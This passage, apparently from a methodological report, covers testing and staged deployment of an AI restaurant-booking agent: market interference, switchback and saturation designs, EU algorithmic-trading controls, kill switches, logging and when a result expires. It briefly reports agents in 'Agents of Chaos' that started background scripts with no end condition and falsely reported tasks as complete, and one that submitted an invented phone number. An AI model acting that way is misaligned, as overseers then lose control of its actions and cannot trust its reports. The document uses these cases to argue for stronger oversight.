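(success if everyone has the new agent) − (success if nobody has it) = 50 − 50 = 0.

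Interference can also hide a benefit. If the new agent quickly cancels reservations its users don't need, the freed tables are available to both groups. Both success rates might rise from 50 to 55 percent, and the test would show no difference.

Errors of this kind can be large in real markets. *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* (2020) cites an auction experiment in which competition between bidders made the estimated effect wrong by a factor of two. It also cites a simulation in which a test of a marketplace's search and recommendation algorithms overestimated the effect by 50 percent. The seriousness of the problem depends on scarcity. When there are more good tables than diners, users hardly compete, and an ordinary comparison may be accurate enough.

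### Comparing whole markets

One remedy is to give the new agent to everyone in some cities and nobody in others. If each city has 200 users and 100 tables, the success rate is 50 percent in both groups of cities, so the test correctly finds no difference between them.

Assigning versions by city leaves the experiment with only as many independent units as there are cities, however many users live in them. If success rates vary between cities with a standard deviation of 5 points, the formula for comparing two versions over repeated runs gives about 16 cities per version for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point effect. Detecting a 2-point effect with the same probability takes about 98 cities per version, or 196 in total, and few booking companies operate in that many comparable cities.

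The design also assumes that the agent used in one city doesn't affect results in another. Diners who cross a city boundary violate this assumption slightly. A rival company violates it more if it sees the new agent's tactics in Chicago and updates its own agent everywhere, because the cities with the old agent then face tougher competition too. Comparing cities therefore accounts well for competition for tables but may miss reactions by companies that operate nationally.

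Experiments that randomize by market can treat a cluster of listings, rather than a city, as a market. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) describes an Airbnb experiment that raised guests' fees for some listings, chosen at random either individually or in clusters. The experiment found clear evidence of interference bias and showed that clustering can reduce it. Clustering made the experiment more complicated to run, but the paper suggests that the extra work can be worthwhile for many marketplaces.

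A platform can also randomize both sides of the market, for example by using the new agent only when a selected user contacts a selected restaurant. *The Double Diagonal Estimator* (2026) compares pairs in which both sides were selected with pairs in which neither was, and uses the mixed pairs to correct for interference. It proves that, when effects are small, this estimate is too low on average and an older estimate from the same design is too high. Reporting both would give a rough range for the true effect.

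### Alternating over time

In a switchback experiment, everyone uses one version for a period and then everyone uses the other, so users with different versions never compete at the same moment. A company that operates in only one city can run this kind of experiment. In the example, half of the users get a table under each version.

Switching between versions on a regular schedule can confuse the agent's effect with that of the time of day. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) gives the example of a ride service that switches every hour. Because a day has an even number of hours, the morning rush from eight to nine always gets the same version. Periods of random length avoid this. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) identifies another source of error in the other experiments that a platform often runs at the same time.

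The more serious difficulty for agents is carryover, the effect of an earlier period on the current one. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) offers a test that assumes carryover lasts no more than a chosen number of periods and that nobody reacts to a switch in advance. Testers can reject durations that are too short, but this gives them only a lower limit on how long carryover lasts, so they can't be sure that a longer period would be long enough.

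If restaurants base their decisions on the past four weeks, a company that switches versions weekly will see them respond to a mixture of both. It could keep each version for eight weeks and ignore the first four, but a year would contain only six full periods, three for each version. Restaurants that read about the schedule might also hold tables back before the new version returns. Switching therefore works best for effects that appear and vanish within hours, such as competition for today's tables, and worst for slow changes in habits or rules.

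### Comparing several shares of use

A randomized saturation design randomly varies the share of users who get the agent from market to market, then randomly picks those users within each market. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) describes it as a mixture of the two simpler designs, because it becomes an ordinary comparison of users when every market has the same share, and a comparison of whole markets when every share is either 0 or 100 percent. The table extends the example to five cities, each with 200 users and 100 tables, and gives success rates in percent.

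| Users with the new agent | With the new agent | With the old agent | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50 | 50 |
| 25 percent | 80 | 40 | 50 |
| 50 percent | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| 75 percent | 60 | 20 | 50 |
| All | 50 | – | 50 |

The last column shows that release brings no overall gain, and the third shows who loses when the early users gain. The two agents differ by 40 points at every intermediate share, so a smaller test group would have been just as misleading. In other markets, the share does affect the bias. *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021) finds that the share with the least bias can also make the estimate noisier.

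This design provides the most information, but it needs the most markets because each share should be tested in several. It also relies on the markets being separate. According to *Independent-Set Design of Experiments for Estimating Treatment and Spillover Effects* (2023), its estimates become inaccurate when the groups aren't isolated.

A company with a single market might instead raise the share of people using the agent step by step, then extrapolate the average result to 100 percent. *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2022) shows that this can give an unbiased estimate of the total effect even if nobody knows who affects whom. This mainly requires that each person's result depend on others only through simple combinations of a few people's treatments. The average result is then a low-degree polynomial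 in the share of people using the agent, so a few early points determine the rest of the curve.

If the curve is a straight line, two points are enough to forecast the success rate at full release. Suppose the success rate of all users is 50 percent before release and 50.5 percent when a tenth of them have the new agent. The forecast is then 55 percent. But an error of half a point in the second measurement becomes an error of 5 points in the forecast, and a more complicated curve magnifies errors further. Competition for scarce tables can also break the condition, because everyone affects everyone else. The success rate can then drop suddenly, as it did for the copies competing for 50 tables, and a curve fitted to data from small shares of users would not predict the drop.

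### How trading algorithms enter a market

Financial regulators have dealt with similar problems for years, because a trading algorithm can change the prices it responds to. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) sets out what investment firms must do before and after they release a trading algorithm.

A firm must first test the algorithm in an environment separate from live trading. The tests have to ensure that it doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working in stressed markets. A person designated by senior management must approve its release. The firm must also check that the algorithm communicates correctly with the trading venue's system, and repeat this check before a material update to the algorithm and whenever the venue's system changes materially.

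Since a separate environment can't reproduce the real market, the European Commission adds a stage of controlled deployment. Before release, the firm must limit the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions, and the number of venues it uses. The limits should be cautious, and the firm should monitor the algorithm more closely than usual, even if it has already succeeded on another venue. Later duties include an annual self-assessment, stress testing, and a record of what each material change was, when it was made, and who made and approved it.

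The firm must also be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue ("kill functionality" in the regulation). To do this, it must always know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order.

These rules cover changes in the algorithm and the venue much better than changes in the other traders. They don't require new tests when a competitor with a different strategy arrives, although that could matter more than a small software update. A firm might notice the change through monitoring or at the next annual review.

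Evidence on how well the rules work is mostly about whether firms follow them. The Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined compliance with the British version. According to Global Trading's *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance*, the review covered ten firms and found better governance than in 2018 but material weaknesses in compliance oversight, testing and surveillance. The FCA confirmed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had required attestations from two firms, which it uses to make sure that firms make progress. The sample is too small to estimate how common such weaknesses are, but the findings show that firms can still have weak testing after years of binding rules.

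National authorities in the EU have also differed in how they supervise areas including testing, outsourcing and the controls that check orders before they reach the market. ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, issued non-binding guidance in response. The law firm Macfarlanes notes that the regulation never mentions AI, although ESMA expects firms to consider it in their annual self-assessments.

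None of this shows whether the rules prevent market disruptions, because serious ones such as the Flash Crash are rare and there is no comparable market without the rules. The main argument for controlled deployment is that an algorithm with a low order limit can do less damage before someone stops it.

### Releasing the booking agent in stages

The company could apply the same approach by limiting its agent to 1 percent of the platform's users, then 5, 20 and 50 percent. It should also cap how many requests each copy may send and how many reservations it may hold. At each stage, the company learns how the agent performs only at shares up to the current one, so a good result at 5 percent justifies trying 20 percent but not advertising a success rate for half the city.

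Each stage might last eight weeks, like the periods in the switchback example, to give restaurants time to adjust. The whole release would then take 32 weeks. An update to the agent would restart the current stage, so monthly model releases would make it hard to finish one. A company that won't wait that long can shorten the stages, but it should then claim less, for instance by giving a success rate only for the first month after release.

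The company should choose the stopping conditions before the release, while it has no results to defend. Some conditions should be absolute. For example, a single reservation made without the user's confirmation might be enough to halt the release, since the harness is supposed to make that impossible. Other conditions have to allow for chance. If the company stopped whenever the weekly success rate fell below a level that chance alone would produce in 5 percent of weeks, it would have a 46 percent probability of at least one false alarm in 12 weeks (1 − 0.95¹²).

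A stricter threshold avoids most false alarms. With 1,000 independent requests a week and an expected success rate of 82 percent, a rate below about 78.4 percent would occur by chance only about once in 740 weeks. If the true rate fell to 76 percent, the measured rate would still have about a 96 percent chance of falling below the threshold in the first week. Failures that happen together make false alarms more common, so the company should base the threshold on how much the weekly rate has actually varied.

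The company also needs stopping conditions based on effects on other people, such as limits on complaints from restaurants, on the number of tables restaurants hold back, and on how far success rates fall for people who use other agents. If the company can't see those people's results, it may have to ask the platform for them.

A booking agent's shut-off should stop new requests and withdraw those that restaurants haven't accepted, but canceling confirmed reservations would leave users without a table. The trading rules similarly cover only unexecuted orders. The shut-off also has to stop any programs the agent has started. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent given a simple monitoring task created two background scripts with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete.

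Switching an agent off doesn't necessarily undo the harm. Restaurants that have moved their Friday tables to telephone bookings may keep them there after the agent is gone. This is a reason to start with a small share even if the company can switch the agent off within seconds.

### What to log

A useful log records the agent's exact version and the user's settings. For each request, it also records the starting conditions, the agent's actions and stated confidence, the platform's replies and every human intervention. The outcome should come from the platform's records, because agents in *Agents of Chaos* reported tasks as complete when they weren't. The company also needs a dated record of its share of use, the platform's rules and any changes it notices in restaurants or rivals.

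Kapoor and colleagues recommend doing dry runs before the live test, stating clearly what the test measures, and reporting its cost. They also recommend publishing logs so that outsiders can check the analysis, and adding an automated monitor that flags problems during the run. Nobody noticed the invented phone number until after the agent had submitted it.

Even with a complete log, the company may not be able to tell why an agent failed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a study of failures in 127 multi-agent systems. The best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5 percent of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2 percent. The company should test an automated diagnosis before relying on it, for example by replaying the request with the suspected step corrected.

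On an open platform, several parties also hold different parts of the evidence. A restaurant sees a flood of requests but may not know which company's agent sent them, while the company can see its agent's session but not the effect on the restaurant. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a protocol through which an affected party could ask the agent's vendor to trace an interaction to the session and account behind it, without the agent having to reveal its owner to everyone it deals with. Without something like this, a restaurant may find it easier to block all agents than to report the one causing the problem.

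### When a claim expires

A result from a live test describes a particular period, so the company has to decide in advance which events will make it no longer valid. The following table lists the main ones for the booking agent.

| Event | Why the old figure may fail | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model, harness, instructions or tools | The agent's policy has changed | The baseline, the tests with responsive counterparts and the staged release |
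| New platform rule or interface | The same actions may have different results | A check that the agent complies, then a small live stage |
| New kind of counterpart, such as restaurants' own AI agents | The response rule has changed | Tests with the new counterpart, then a small live stage |
| Share of use above the tested range | Copies may compete and provoke stronger reactions | The next stage of the release |
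| End of the stated period | Small changes may have accumulated | The live measurement |

Repeating the whole process after every small change would be impractical. For a minor update, the company can rerun the recorded test and compare how many requests the old and new versions send, how often they cancel and which restaurants they choose. If the results are nearly the same, counterparts have less reason to respond differently, and a shorter live stage may be enough. But a platform with a strict request limit could react to a tiny increase, so the company should look closely at any behavior near a known limit.

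The company controls only the first and fourth of these events. Reid and colleagues argue more generally that in open environments, the available controls increasingly lie outside the organization that deploys the agent. A platform can promise notice of rule changes, but a rival won't announce its new tactics, and a restaurant may start using its own agent without telling anyone.

If the live success rate falls, the company can rerun the September recording with the current agent. A lower score than before suggests that the agent has changed, perhaps because the model's provider altered something. If the score is the same, the company should check whether users have started asking for harder tables, and then whether restaurants or rivals have changed. Flehmig and colleagues suggest showing a human operator the agent's internal workings alongside any alert about unfamiliar inputs, because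 the agent may have handled an unfamiliar situation well.

Changes can also cancel out. If restaurants release fewer tables and a large rival leaves the platform in the same month, the success rate could stay at 82 percent. The old claim would then be accurate only by coincidence, and the company would have no evidence of how well the agent would do if another rival replaced the first.
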